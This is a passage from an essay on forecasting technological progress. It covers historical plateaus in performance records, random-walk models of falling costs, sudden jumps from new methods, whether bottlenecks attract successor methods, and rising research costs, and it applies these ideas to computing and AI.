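| Highest superconducting temperature | 1910–2020 | 1988, 27 |
| Particle accelerator energy | 1930–2010 | 1935, 5; 1960, 20 (slowdowns, not full stops) |
| Intensity of artificial light | 1936–2010 | 1943, 17; 1976, 19 |
| Optical fibre, bandwidth times distance | 1975–2000 | 1985, 5 |
| Longest bridge span | 1900–2020 | 1937, 45 |

\* Still running when the data ended.

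The median plateau lasted 18 years, and eight of the 18 plateaus lasted at least 20. Altogether, the series progressed for about 460 years and were stalled for 376, or about 45 per cent of the time. With 18 stalls in 460 years of progress, a progressing series had about a 4 per cent chance of stalling each year. If that rate were constant, a series that is progressing now would have roughly a one-in-three chance of stalling within ten years.

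At least three plateaus were still running when the data ended, so 21 years understates how long plateaus last. If they end at a constant rate, the usual correction is to divide the total stalled time by the number of plateaus that ended, which gives 376/15, or about 25 years. On that assumption, a stalled series has about a one-in-three chance of restarting within ten years. These numbers are rough and the sample is small, but they are far from what we would expect if a successor always arrived on time.

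Progress can slow to almost nothing for decades and then resume without a new paradigm, as it did with the longest bridge span. The record more than doubled between 1929 and 1937, from 564 metres to the Golden Gate Bridge's 1,280. The next record holder, the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge in New York (1964), was only 18 metres longer. The survey's 45 years end at about the time the Humber Bridge in England reached 1,410 metres, and in 1998 a Japanese bridge reached 1,991. All of these are suspension bridges with steel cables. The collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940 made designers wary of light, flexible decks for a while, but the wait was presumably long mainly because few places needed a longer span.

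The record height for structures barely rose between 1963, when a 628-metre television mast in North Dakota held it, and the construction of the 828-metre Burj Khalifa in Dubai. A Polish radio mast added 18 metres to the record in 1974 but collapsed in 1991. Some time after the North Dakota mast went up, US regulators adopted a strong presumption against masts above 2,000 feet (610 metres), and broadcasters had little reason to fight it. Meanwhile, the record for buildings rose from 381 metres in 1963 to 508 metres in 2004, so a forecaster who tracked buildings would have seen progress during most of the plateau.

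Research on superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough, came closer to a scientific dead end. A family of copper-based ceramics raised the record temperature for superconductivity from about 23 kelvin in 1986 to 125 kelvin in 1988. AI Impacts counts a 27-year plateau between that record and 2015, when a hydrogen compound reached 203 kelvin. But that compound superconducts only under more than a million atmospheres of pressure, so the length of the plateau depends on whether records set under pressure count. If they do, the plateau was shorter, because a ceramic had already reached 164 kelvin under pressure in 1994. At ordinary pressure, the record stayed at about 135 kelvin from 1993 into the 2020s, so the plateau continued past 2015.

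Laser intensity reached a plateau that did end with a new method. Lasers raised the maximum intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, but the record then did not rise for 19 years because a sufficiently intense pulse damages the amplifier it passes through. In 1985, Donna Strickland and Gérard Mourou at the University of Rochester published a solution, which was to stretch the pulse in time, amplify it while it is weak, and then compress it. The record did not rise again until about ten years later, so about half of the plateau came after the solution was published.

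AI Impacts lists possible causes of plateaus but doesn't test them. They include physical limits, weak incentives, and limits on the size of the system around the technology. The last might apply to locomotives, since tracks and tunnels restrict their size. The list also includes the Second World War. Five of the 18 plateaus began between 1937 and 1943, but the war can't explain most of their length, because four of the five lasted until 1960 or later.

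The survey has weaknesses that affect the base rate in different directions. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, and counted two five-year pauses in power plant efficiency but not the period from 1973 to 1986 when the superconducting record stood at about 23 kelvin. The result also depends on the choice of measure, since accelerators kept up their earlier pace from 1960 to 1980 when measured by fixed-target equivalent energy. The land speed data stop at the record of October 1997, which still stood at the end of 2025. Including those later years would add a fourth plateau, longer than the other three.

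Sampling is the more serious problem. Three of the series come from Sahal's 1981 book. The other eight come from AI Impacts' own research on sudden jumps in technology, for which it sought out trends likely to contain one. A jump worth decades of progress will often be followed by a long wait, because the next record is much harder to set. So the survey probably contains more long plateaus than a random sample of technologies would.

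### Steps and waits within a single method

The records in the survey pass from one method to another, whereas Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, followed each method separately. They wanted to test the standard picture, in which a new technology performs worse than the old one at first, improves along an S-curve, overtakes it once and stays ahead. They thought some of the evidence for this picture was circular. If people call a technology radical because it beat the old one, radical technologies will always appear to win. Sood and Tellis therefore defined a new technology by its scientific principle, regardless of its performance. By this definition, a laser printer is a new technology compared with a dot-matrix printer, which strikes an inked ribbon with pins, but a dot-matrix printer with more pins is not.

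One study tracked the performance of 14 technologies in four markets (desktop memory, display monitors, desktop printers and data transfer), using one main measure in each, such as resolution for printers. Performance typically stayed flat for a long time and then improved sharply, in irregular steps that did not fit a single S-curve. The performance curves of some rival technologies crossed several times and others never crossed, so a single crossing was not a reliable pattern.

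This weakens the usual reading of an S-curve. A manager who sees a technology flatten may conclude that it is mature and abandon it just before its next step. A new method can also overtake an old one and then fall behind again. Part of the pattern may come from how companies sell products. Printer resolutions, for example, tend to come in standard sizes such as 300, 600 and 1,200 dots per inch. All four markets are also in electronics. Still, if methods often pause and then resume, a few flat years are weak evidence that a method is finished.

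Sood and Tellis, with two co-authors, later built a forecasting model on this idea, called SAW, for "step and wait". *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* reports that SAW predicted better than the Gompertz law, an S-shaped curve with a slower approach to its ceiling, and the Bass model, which marketers use for the spread of new products. Neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law, the equivalent rule for disk storage, held for every technology even within a single market. More competitors were associated with smaller steps and longer waits, which is surprising if one expects competition to speed up progress. Technologies that had already taken several steps tended to take smaller ones at shorter intervals. Technologies with long average waits continued to take large steps, so a long pause in one of them doesn't necessarily mean that little improvement remains.

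### Costs as a random walk

The evidence for steady progress is better when the measure is cost. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and modelled the cost of each as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift μ is the average yearly change in y, which is negative when a technology is getting cheaper, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. The older approach fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treated each departure from it as temporary. But in a random walk, a bad year raises the starting point for all later years.

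Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term is the accumulation of future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year, so the term grows with the square of the horizon. With five years of data (m = 5) and a 20-year horizon (τ = 20), the bracket is 20 + 80 = 100, and most of the uncertainty comes from the poorly estimated drift. With 33 years of data, the bracket drops to about 32.

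To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond put themselves in the position of past forecasters. Using only six years of data each time, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead and compared them with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but their mean square was about twice as large. The reason appears to be that shocks are correlated, so that a bad year tends to follow a bad year. Farmer and Lafond represented this with a parameter θ, which carries part of each year's shock into the next, and the variance became

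K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

They set θ at 0.63 because that value matched the errors, so the match in overall size proves little. The same value also worked at nearly all horizons and for technologies as different as hard disks and polyester, which is more impressive. Forecasts improved with more years of data, up to the 16 they tried in the main test, as one would expect if the underlying rates of progress are fairly stable.

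Solar panels make a good worked example. Their price fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, after inflation, to $0.82 per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following forecasts from 2013, in 2013 dollars:

| Years ahead | Median price per watt | Range with a two-in-three chance | Chance the price is no lower than in 2013 |
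|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.64–0.86 | 26% |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.31–0.80 | 14% |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.15–0.62 | 8% |
| 17 | $0.15 | $0.05–0.42 | 5% |

The last row is the forecast for 2030, and its 5 per cent is Farmer and Lafond's figure. It would be just over 1 per cent if the shocks were uncorrelated. Forecasts further ahead have a wider range but a smaller chance of no net progress, because the drift grows in proportion to time while the random shocks partly cancel. By the end of 2024, panels sold in China for about ten cents a watt, or roughly seven cents in 2013 dollars, while the median forecast for that year was 27 cents. The price was far below the median but still inside the 95 per cent range, and some manufacturers were selling at a loss.

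In the model, stalls are more likely when the noise is large relative to the drift. It gives solar prices a 14 per cent chance of a five-year halt from any given starting point. For transistor costs, which had a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24, the chance is less than one in 2,000.

Farmer and Lafond find that, at long horizons, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast. This bias is not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, but there is evidence of it beyond that, where the data are thinner. Trends sometimes break, and the model does not represent breaks explicitly, but the errors that Farmer and Lafond measured include their effect.

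Later work has looked at what drives the trend. Under *Wright's law*, every doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the unit cost by a fixed percentage. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond and colleagues, 2017) compared this with the version of Moore's law in which cost depends only on time, and found that the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. This makes sense if production grows exponentially, because when total output grows as exp(gt) and cost changes as exp(μt), cost is also proportional to total output raised to the power μ/g, so both laws describe the same data.

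Forecasts based on accumulated production and forecasts based on time would differ if production suddenly slowed down or sped up. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied one such case, American military production in the Second World War, when demand depended on the war more than on price. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to accumulated experience and half to a trend that continued regardless. If this holds more generally, a technology that loses its customers will improve more slowly but won't necessarily stop improving.

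### Why steady costs and stalled records can coexist

Farmer and Lafond's trends look more regular than those of the technologies that were stalled 45 per cent of the time, partly because they dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for showing no statistically significant improvement. Among these were crude oil, American corn and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Coal, which they discuss separately, cost about as much when they wrote as in 1890. They used each technology's whole history to decide which to drop, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. The share they dropped, about one in five, is itself a useful base rate for no clear improvement, although a few of the 13 series cover only about ten years and may have been too short to reveal a slow trend.

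The remaining 53 technologies are also a narrow sample. Thirty-nine are chemicals, metals and similar materials, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, just before the oil crisis raised the cost of making many chemicals. Half of the series have 15 or fewer years of data, too few to contain a 21-year plateau. A technology that spent most of its recorded history on a plateau would also have failed the test for improvement.

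Costs also tend to fall more smoothly than record performance improves. Manufacturers can cut costs in many independent ways, such as using cheaper materials, reducing waste and building larger factories, and these small gains tend to add up to a smooth trend. Every customer benefits from the savings, whereas a record requires someone to build one extreme object and someone else to pay for it. The record for the longest bridge can stand for decades while ordinary bridges get cheaper every year. Eight of the eleven series in the plateau survey are records of this kind.

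Researchers can disagree about whether the same stretch of data is a plateau or noise. In the early 2000s, solar prices moved well off their trend and hardly fell for some years, as panel makers ran short of purified silicon. Somebody marking plateaus by eye would probably have counted this one. In the random-walk model, Farmer and Lafond note, the episode increased K and widened the forecasts.

A forecaster therefore has to know whether a measure is a record or a cost. In AI, the best score any model has reached on a test is a record, and the price of reaching a given score is a cost. The history of costs gives more reason than the history of records to expect a steady trend over the next ten years, but neither sample provides much evidence about whether a trend will stay steady for fifty.

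### How often a new method brings a sudden jump

Sood and Tellis described a pattern of both stalls and sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured such jumps by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. In 1987, for example, a ceramic of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen raised the record temperature for superconductivity from about 35 to 93 kelvin. The record had previously risen by 0.41 kelvin a year, so the gain of 58 kelvin amounted to about 140 years of progress.

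Of the 38 trends in the study, 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 had one equal to a century or more. AI Impacts judged only 20 of the 88 jumps robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century, including nuclear weapons, which raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress. Another five events produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years (Grace 2020).

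These frequencies are too high for technology in general. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers first collected about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous, then looked for data on them. They treat their results as a loose upper bound, though they covered some trends only briefly and may have missed jumps in them. Even in this sample, large robust jumps accounted for only 14 per cent of a trend's total progress on average.

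Jumps appeared in 13 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. They appeared in only two of the six trends that tracked how well a product served its main purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, and neither of those two had a jump worth a century of progress. A single feature is easier to push to an extreme if someone is willing to neglect everything else. Korzekwa, who worked on the study, thinks many of the jumps in ship size and structure height happened because somebody had the money and the desire to build something huge using existing methods.

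Many new methods arrived without a jump. Particle accelerators changed methods repeatedly but never had a jump worth ten years of progress on any of three measures. Telecommunications didn't have one either when optical fibre replaced copper. The airspeed record had one, worth 19 years, but it came in 1956 with the Fairey Delta 2, a refined jet, more than ten years after the first jet record. Korzekwa also found that lesser-known advances had often narrowed the gap before the famous one. For instance, the big jump in light intensity, worth about a thousand years of progress, came before the laser, from explosive-driven argon flashes that researchers built during the war.

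As with optical fibre, the gain from a new method often came after the switch, as faster progress. In 1963, a jet car took the land speed record from cars with driven wheels for the first time, raising it by about 3 per cent, from the 634 km/h set in 1947 to 656 km/h. The record had been rising by about 3 km/h a year, but by November 1965 it had reached 967 km/h.

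## Why would a technology find a way around a bottleneck?

New methods rescued some trends and never arrived for others. There is a general argument for expecting them to arrive, and it has four premises:

1. People can achieve the function in many ways.
2. A visible bottleneck draws effort towards itself.
3. Alternative methods already exist in an undeveloped state.
4. The demand that paid for the old method will pay for the next one.

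If all four hold, the trend in the function should outlast any one method. Such a technology can be called *protean*, after Proteus, a Greek sea god who changed shape to escape capture, because its methods change while its function continues.

The researcher Lizka Vaintrob describes a pattern in disputes about forecasts. Some people point to a rising curve, and others reply that whatever drives it has a limit. The second group is often right about that driver. Chipmakers run out of room for more transistors, for example, or AI companies run short of good text. Then something nobody had listed makes up for the loss, and the curve continues roughly in line with the naive forecast. Vaintrob explains that the drivers people can name are only part of the cause. A vaguer cause often lies behind them, such as a strong incentive to make progress, and it also pushes people towards methods that forecasters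 aren't watching. She concludes that simple extrapolation deserves some weight, because people who reason from specific drivers tend to overrate the obstacles.

Each of the four premises is false for some technologies, and a forecaster has to check them case by case.

### One function, many methods

The number of available methods depends on how broadly one defines the function. In 1860 a letter took about ten days to cross the Atlantic by steamship. From 1866 a telegraph cable carried messages across in minutes. The cable was a new method if the function was sending news, but not if it was carrying passengers, who still had to cross by ship.

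A way around a bottleneck can end the trend that people were measuring. Once satellites took over the SR-71's job, reconnaissance kept improving but the airspeed record stopped rising. Anyone who uses the general argument therefore has to specify which trend they expect to continue.

A long list of candidate methods is also less reassuring if the methods all depend on the same thing. Suppose ten methods each have a 5 per cent chance of working within ten years. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. Now suppose all ten need the same new material, which has a 20 per cent chance of being found, and that if it is found, each method has an independent 25 per cent chance of working. Each still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 0.2 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰), or 19 per cent.

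Shared obstacles like this are common. In *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, Ayres (1987) blamed slow progress in steel-making, engines, turbines and several other mature technologies mostly on the limited strength of engineering materials, especially at high temperatures.

Industries can also commit to one method so thoroughly that the others stop being practical. *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks* (2011) makes this point about general purpose technologies, which many industries build on. To get the full benefit of such a technology, the industries have to coordinate on a particular technological direction, and this makes it harder to change course.

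### Does a bottleneck attract the effort to remove it?

The economic historian Rosenberg (1969) argued in *The Direction of Technological Change* that firms look for improvements where complex machinery makes problems hard to ignore. When one part gets much better, the parts around it hold it back, and engineers can see exactly where. The wish to cut costs can't explain why firms look in some places and not in others, because they would welcome a saving anywhere.

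At the Paris Exposition of 1900, Frederick Taylor and his associates showed cutting tools made of a new steel that stayed hard when hot. The tools could take heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous maximum of about 20. Existing lathes could neither run that fast nor withstand the strain, so manufacturers redesigned the frame, the drive and the controls. Some of the improvements went well beyond what the new steel required, such as gearboxes that let the operator change speed with a lever. Rosenberg concluded that the size of a discovery need not match the size of the problem that prompted it.

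He counted strikes and wartime shortages among these "focusing devices" too. In the 1830s, after a strike by his boiler-makers, the Manchester engineer William Fairbairn developed a riveting machine. By Fairbairn's account, two men and a boy could use it to do in an hour what had taken three men and a boy a twelve-hour day. That is a sixteenfold gain per hour of labour, counting a boy as a full worker.

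Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, found the same pattern in *Networks of Power* (1983), his history of electricity supply. He called the part of a system that lags behind the rest a *reverse salient*, after a section of a military front that has fallen behind the advance. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), many inventors worked separately on the weak points in generators, transformers, lamps and motors, and often reached the same solution at the same time. Ayres gives the example of the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed rival claims on the same day in 1876. Simultaneous invention is probably the best evidence that bottlenecks attract effort, since it suggests that progress would have continued without any one of the inventors.

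Effort is more productive when somebody has framed the problem well. Lecture slides from TU Delft's *Systems Approach* (2010) explain that engineers must restate a reverse salient as a "critical problem" they know how to attack, and that there may be several ways to restate it. Thomas Edison's direct-current stations could supply only the centre of a town, because the cables lost too much power. Delivering power P at voltage V takes a current of P/V, so a cable with resistance R wastes P²R/V². Ten times the voltage would cut the loss to a hundredth, but household lamps needed about 110 volts.

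Edison treated this as a problem of transmission. His three-wire system put 220 volts between the outer wires while each lamp still received 110. At double the voltage, each wire needs only a quarter of the copper for the same percentage loss, so three wires need three-eighths as much copper as the original two. Long distances were still too expensive. Alternating current solved the problem because a transformer can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again for the lamp. According to the Delft slides, failing to formulate a critical problem may encourage a rival system, and in this case alternating current won out over direct current.

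Engineers sometimes start on a successor while the old method still works well. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant attributed this to a *presumptive anomaly*. This occurs when science implies that the current method will fail under future conditions, or that a very different method would do much better. In the 1920s, aerodynamic theory implied both that propellers would become inefficient near the speed of sound and that a gas turbine could work well, although piston aircraft were still breaking records. Ayres describes a similar case at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Around 1940, its managers foresaw that the relays in telephone exchanges would consume huge amounts of electricity by the 1960s. A team of three did most of the work on the replacement, and by 1948 Bell had working transistors.

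But people who foresee a limit may still put little effort into getting around it. Britain's Air Ministry declined to support Frank Whittle's jet engine, and in 1935 he let the patent lapse rather than pay a £5 renewal fee. Whittle and Hans von Ohain both came from outside the aircraft engine industry. *Unlearning Ineffective or Obsolete Technologies* suggests that insiders may be slow to respond because technical experts owe their income and status to the existing method, and their training can keep them from noticing changes elsewhere. Effort doesn't guarantee a solution either. Chip engineers understood the threat to clock speeds years in advance but never found a way to keep speeds rising.

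Rosenberg wrote that historical examples by themselves prove nothing. He also called it nonsense to think that new constraints are good for you, though some constraints had been beneficial. His examples are mostly problems that somebody solved, but body armour is an exception. Sixteenth-century armourers worked hard to keep up with firearms, and by 1588 a suit made for the duc de Guise weighed over 100 pounds even without the leg pieces. By the middle of the next century, infantry commonly wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin. The bottleneck was obvious and skilled people tried to solve it, but no armour a soldier could carry would stop the bullets.

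Rosenberg also thought these pressures worked better in industry than in farming, because factory engineers met the problems themselves and could solve them. Farmers could see a crop failing but had to wait for specialists in genetics and soil chemistry. By this reasoning AI is well placed, since the people who run into its bottlenecks are mostly the researchers who would have to remove them.

### Methods waiting on the shelf

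An alternative can stay undeveloped for a long time until another technology catches up. According to TR News, a transport research magazine, Thomas Savery built a working high-pressure steam engine in about 1698. The boilers and pipes of the time could not safely hold the pressure, and the design fell into disuse. Ayres dates practical high-pressure engines to Richard Trevithick and others in 1802–1804, about a century later.

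Small gains in a supporting technology can suddenly become valuable. Smelting iron ore takes about 1,100 °C, but making low-carbon steel in quantity takes more than 1,540 °C. Ayres notes that raising a furnace from 1,300 to 1,350 °C therefore brought little benefit, while going from 1,500 to 1,550 °C made a new industry possible. Someone who tracked only the return on each extra degree would have had no reason to expect the jump.

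The fastest replacements came where the scientific work was already done. Rosenberg mentions that Germany perfected nitrogen fixation during the First World War, when the British blockade cut off its imports of Chilean nitrates. Fritz Haber had already demonstrated the main process in 1909, and the chemical company BASF had opened a factory for it in 1913. The United States built a synthetic rubber industry within a few years after Japan seized the rubber plantations of South-East Asia, using a type of rubber that German chemists had developed before the war. Money and urgency can supply the large-scale production that both countries lacked, but they can't be relied on to supply a missing discovery.

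In *The Bypass Principle*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that people systematically underrate alternatives because obstacles are concrete and obvious, while the ways around them are not. He writes mainly about the adoption of AI. For example, a company need not wait for a system that can do a programmer's whole job, because it can split the job up and automate the parts. Drexler adds that automating 90 per cent of a production system could multiply output per person tenfold, and that worrying about the other 10 per cent would be a distraction. That 10 per cent would also be the new bottleneck, however, because output per person could not rise further until somebody automated more of it.

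Drexler is right that alternatives are hard to see, but so are many difficulties. After the hydrogen bomb, most scientists assumed that a fusion power plant would be not much harder to build than a fission one. They then discovered instabilities in hot plasma that no known magnetic container could avoid. Ayres calls this kind of obstacle, which people notice only when they get close, a hidden chasm. He thinks people more often see the obstacle but misjudge its size, as with machine translation and chess. In 1987 he wrote that nobody was predicting any more when a computer would beat the best human chess players. One did in 1997, and translation programs became widely useful in the following decades. There is still no commercial fusion power plant. In 1987 all three would have looked like stalled projects that had embarrassed their early supporters, and it is hard to see how a forecaster could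 have used the visibility of the obstacles to pick the two that would succeed.

Any single unused method, however promising, also has poor odds of working. Rosenberg observes in a later essay, *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, that innovating firms have historically had high failure rates. The argument still holds if most alternatives fail, but at least one has to work.

### Who pays for the successor?

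An existing market removes one of the main risks of invention. Rosenberg points out that when a war cut off a raw material, anyone who developed a substitute already knew that customers wanted it and roughly how much they would buy. People who develop a better method for an existing job have the same advantage.

However, customers may be satisfied with the performance they have. A flight of 5,600 kilometres takes about six hours at 930 km/h, and 2.6 hours at Concorde's top speed of roughly 2,150 km/h. If getting to, through and from the airports takes another four hours, more than doubling the speed shortens the whole journey by only about a third, from 10 hours to 6.6. Concorde also burned several times as much fuel per passenger as slower airliners, according to Ayres, and most travellers preferred the cheaper ticket on a slower plane.

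Producers can also have reasons to delay. As an industry matures, it invests in specialized machinery for a standard product, and changing the product means writing that machinery off. Ayres takes this point from William Abernathy, who called it the "productivity dilemma" in his study of the car industry. Ayres also discusses the economist Gerhard Mensch's theory that firms leave radical technologies unused while their existing markets are growing, and turn to them when those markets are saturated. If Mensch is right, a method's success delays its replacement. Other economists have sharply criticized his evidence that major innovations cluster in depressions.

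Early versions of a successor are usually worse than the old method, so they need customers with unusual requirements. In the early 1950s, transistors were too expensive for most uses, but hearing aid makers bought them because they were small and used little power. Satellite builders became early customers for solar cells a few years later. A successor without such customers depends on a government or a rich company to fund it while it is still worse than the old method.

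### When the threatened method improves

Competition from a new method can lead people to improve the old one. This is called the *sailing-ship effect*, because sailing ships kept getting better long after steamships appeared. Builders gave them wire rigging and hulls of iron and later steel, and larger ships needed fewer sailors per ton of cargo. The seven-masted *Thomas W. Lawson*, launched in 1902, used steam winches to handle its sails and needed a crew of fewer than twenty. Rosenberg quotes the historian David Landes, who thought it was no accident that techniques often reach their highest development after something better has made them obsolete. Landes's other examples were the puddling of iron and the stagecoach.

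The effect could keep the trend in the function going for a while without a successor, because the old method still had unused potential. But a successor would have to compete with the improving old method and might take longer to attract money.

The evidence for this effect is disputed. John Howells (2002) re-examined the standard cases and doubted that the effect was real. Sandro Mendonça (2013) studied the original case and argued that sailing ships had been improving well before steam became a serious threat, for unrelated reasons. The cause is also uncertain in the case of gas lighting. Carl Auer von Welsbach patented the gas mantle, a fabric that glows brightly in a flame, in 1885, a few years after Edison's lamp. The mantle greatly increased the light from a given amount of gas and kept gas lighting competitive for decades. But Auer was a chemist studying rare-earth elements, and he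 might well have invented it without any competition from electricity.

Averages can also make a technology appear to improve when it hasn't. Steamships took over the shorter routes first, because on long voyages coal took up space that could have held cargo. The remaining sailing ships were therefore mostly large, long-distance ones, so the average size of sailing ships would have increased even if nobody had built a better one.

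An old method can make a late burst of progress, but this is too unreliable to base a forecast on. Piston aircraft clearly had no such burst and hardly got faster after 1939.

### How long is the wait, and what counts as continuing?

Even if all four premises hold, they don't determine how long the flat stretches last. The blogger titotal raised this objection to Vaintrob, citing the "AI winters", the periods when funding and interest in AI collapsed. Suppose a successor has a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, and the bottleneck then attracts enough effort to double that chance. The average wait falls from 50 years to 25, but a forecast that assumed no interruption would still be wrong for that long.

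Vaintrob answered that the real history was probably messier than a neat series of S-curves, and that she was not claiming progress would stay exactly exponential. She argued that people who focus on particular drivers often significantly overestimate the bottlenecks, and that extrapolation is a useful correction with a good track record. Another participant asked which trends extrapolation had predicted well, and how well. Anyone who extrapolated Spain's economic growth in 2009 would have been badly wrong about the next ten years. Evidence from other technologies suggests that extrapolation has done fairly well for costs and much less well for records.

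Gregory Lewis, who took part in the same discussion, argued that any exponential trend soon runs out of room. A population of 1,000 people growing at 0.9 per cent a year would reach 1,000 × 1.009²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁸¹, after 20,000 years, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practical limits come much earlier. A company, for example, can't be worth more than the whole stock market. Lewis thinks it is safe to predict that a trend will level off but very hard to predict when. He guesses that forecasters should lean weakly towards "soon" unless they understand the mechanism behind the trend, which usually provides much better evidence. When the growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s, for instance, falling birth rates were a better guide to what followed than the earlier curve.

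Vaintrob accepts that physical limits exist but ignores any that a trend would reach only after changing almost everything people care about. That seems reasonable for limits set by atoms, but less so for limits on spending. The largest AI training runs cost about $500 million at the start of 2026. If that cost tripled every year, a single run would cost more than the world's annual output within twelve years. Spending growth would have to slow well before then, even if the method still worked.

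A trend can also appear to continue because people have changed what they measure. Vaintrob says the trend continues in the "true" thing people cared about, whether or not they were measuring it originally. Changing the measure is sometimes fair. Most buyers of computers wanted finished work rather than gigahertz as such, so it made sense to judge later chips by the work they did. But someone whose program could not run on several cores had wanted a faster clock and didn't get one. If people defending a trend can choose the measure afterwards, they can show that almost any technology kept improving at something. Vaintrob acknowledges that measures can mislead. A forecaster can guard against this by naming in advance the measure and the people who are supposed to benefit.

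### A test of how protean a technology is

If this argument is right, a technology's chance of getting around a bottleneck depends on how broad its function is, how many methods remain untried, how strong demand is and how far it is from physical limits. These factors lead to different expectations for flight speed, computing and AI.

| | Flight speed | Computing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of function | Narrow: carry people through the air faster | Broad: process information | Very broad: do tasks that require thought |
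| Untried methods | Few; ramjets and scramjets for crewed flight | Several, including optical chips and new kinds of switch | Unknown; most current methods share networks and chips |
| Demand for more | Weak above airliner speed | Strong | Strong, if revenue keeps up with costs |
| Distance from physical limits | About eightfold, with severe heating much sooner | More than 100,000-fold in energy use | No known limit near human ability |

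Flight speed does badly on most items on the list. An aircraft flying at about 28,000 km/h would be fast enough to orbit the Earth, which leaves room for about an eightfold increase over the jet record of 3,530 km/h. Few customers want even a small part of that increase.

Computing does much better. Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. AI chips of the mid-2020s use roughly 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per arithmetic operation. Even if each operation had to erase a thousand bits, the minimum would be about 170,000 times lower than that. The limit on the present method is much closer. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that CMOS processors could become only about 200 times more efficient, so most of the remaining room for improvement depends on methods that are not yet ready. The function being tested also has to be stated precisely,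 because "process information" passes easily, while "run one sequence of instructions faster" would have done badly in 2004.

Passing the test does not mean a successor will come soon. Superconductors have many uses, from power cables to medical scanners, and one that worked at room temperature would have a huge market. Chemists can try an enormous number of compounds, and no accepted theory rules the goal out. Yet the record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure has been stuck for decades.

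AI has the broadest function of the three. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so no physical law prevents a machine from thinking at a human level on modest power, but we can't tell from this how to build one or how long it would take. Demand carries over easily between methods, because customers pay for useful answers and don't much care how a company produced them. The companies with the largest training runs can also fund research on the next method.

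The number of independent methods is much harder to judge. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute can relieve one another's bottlenecks, but they share networks and chips, so they resemble the ten methods that all needed the same material. Evidence that a quite different kind of system could match today's models, even on a few difficult tasks, would do more to show that AI is protean than another improvement to the same networks.

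## What does it cost to keep a trend going?

From the early 1970s the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but each doubling took more research than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much more. They start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

*Research productivity* is the rate of progress divided by the research effort behind it. Effort here is research spending divided by the pay of skilled workers. This gives an "effective" number of researchers, which treats money spent on equipment as if it had been spent on researchers.

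Doubling every two years is a growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. If effort in 1971 is set at 1, productivity (growth divided by effort) was 35. By 2014 effort was about 18 and growth was still 35 per cent, so productivity had dropped to about 1.9, one eighteenth of its 1971 level. It halved roughly every ten years.

Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine. American corn yields roughly doubled between 1969 and 2009, while research on better corn seed grew more than twentyfold. In drug development, research effort rose about ninefold from 1970 to 2014, and the number of new drugs approved per unit of effort fell to about a fifth of its 1970 level. That ratio was even lower in 2007, so research productivity can recover.

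### When effort stops growing

A short model shows what this means for a trend. Let A be the level of performance and S the research effort, and suppose the growth rate g is

g = c × S × A^(−β)

where c is a constant and β measures how much harder each advance makes the next. To keep g steady, S has to grow at β times g. For chips, effort grew by about 6.7 per cent a year and the transistor count by 35, so β was about 0.19. Each doubling made the next one about 14 per cent more expensive.

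Now suppose effort has been growing at a rate s and then stays flat. The growth rate t years later is

g(t) = g(0) / (1 + s × t)

so it halves after 1/s years. If chip research had stopped expanding, the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to four after 15 years, and to six after 30. The number of transistors would have risen about 37-fold in the first 15 years instead of 180-fold. Progress continues indefinitely in this model, but it no longer follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

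New methods don't prevent the slowdown if each takes more research to develop than the one before. Suppose every tenfold gain in transistor count comes from a new method. Each gain takes 6.6 years if the research effort keeps growing, but the next three take about 8, 13 and 20 years if it stays fixed. New methods still keep arriving, so a list of them wouldn't show the slowdown.

### Does research really become less productive?

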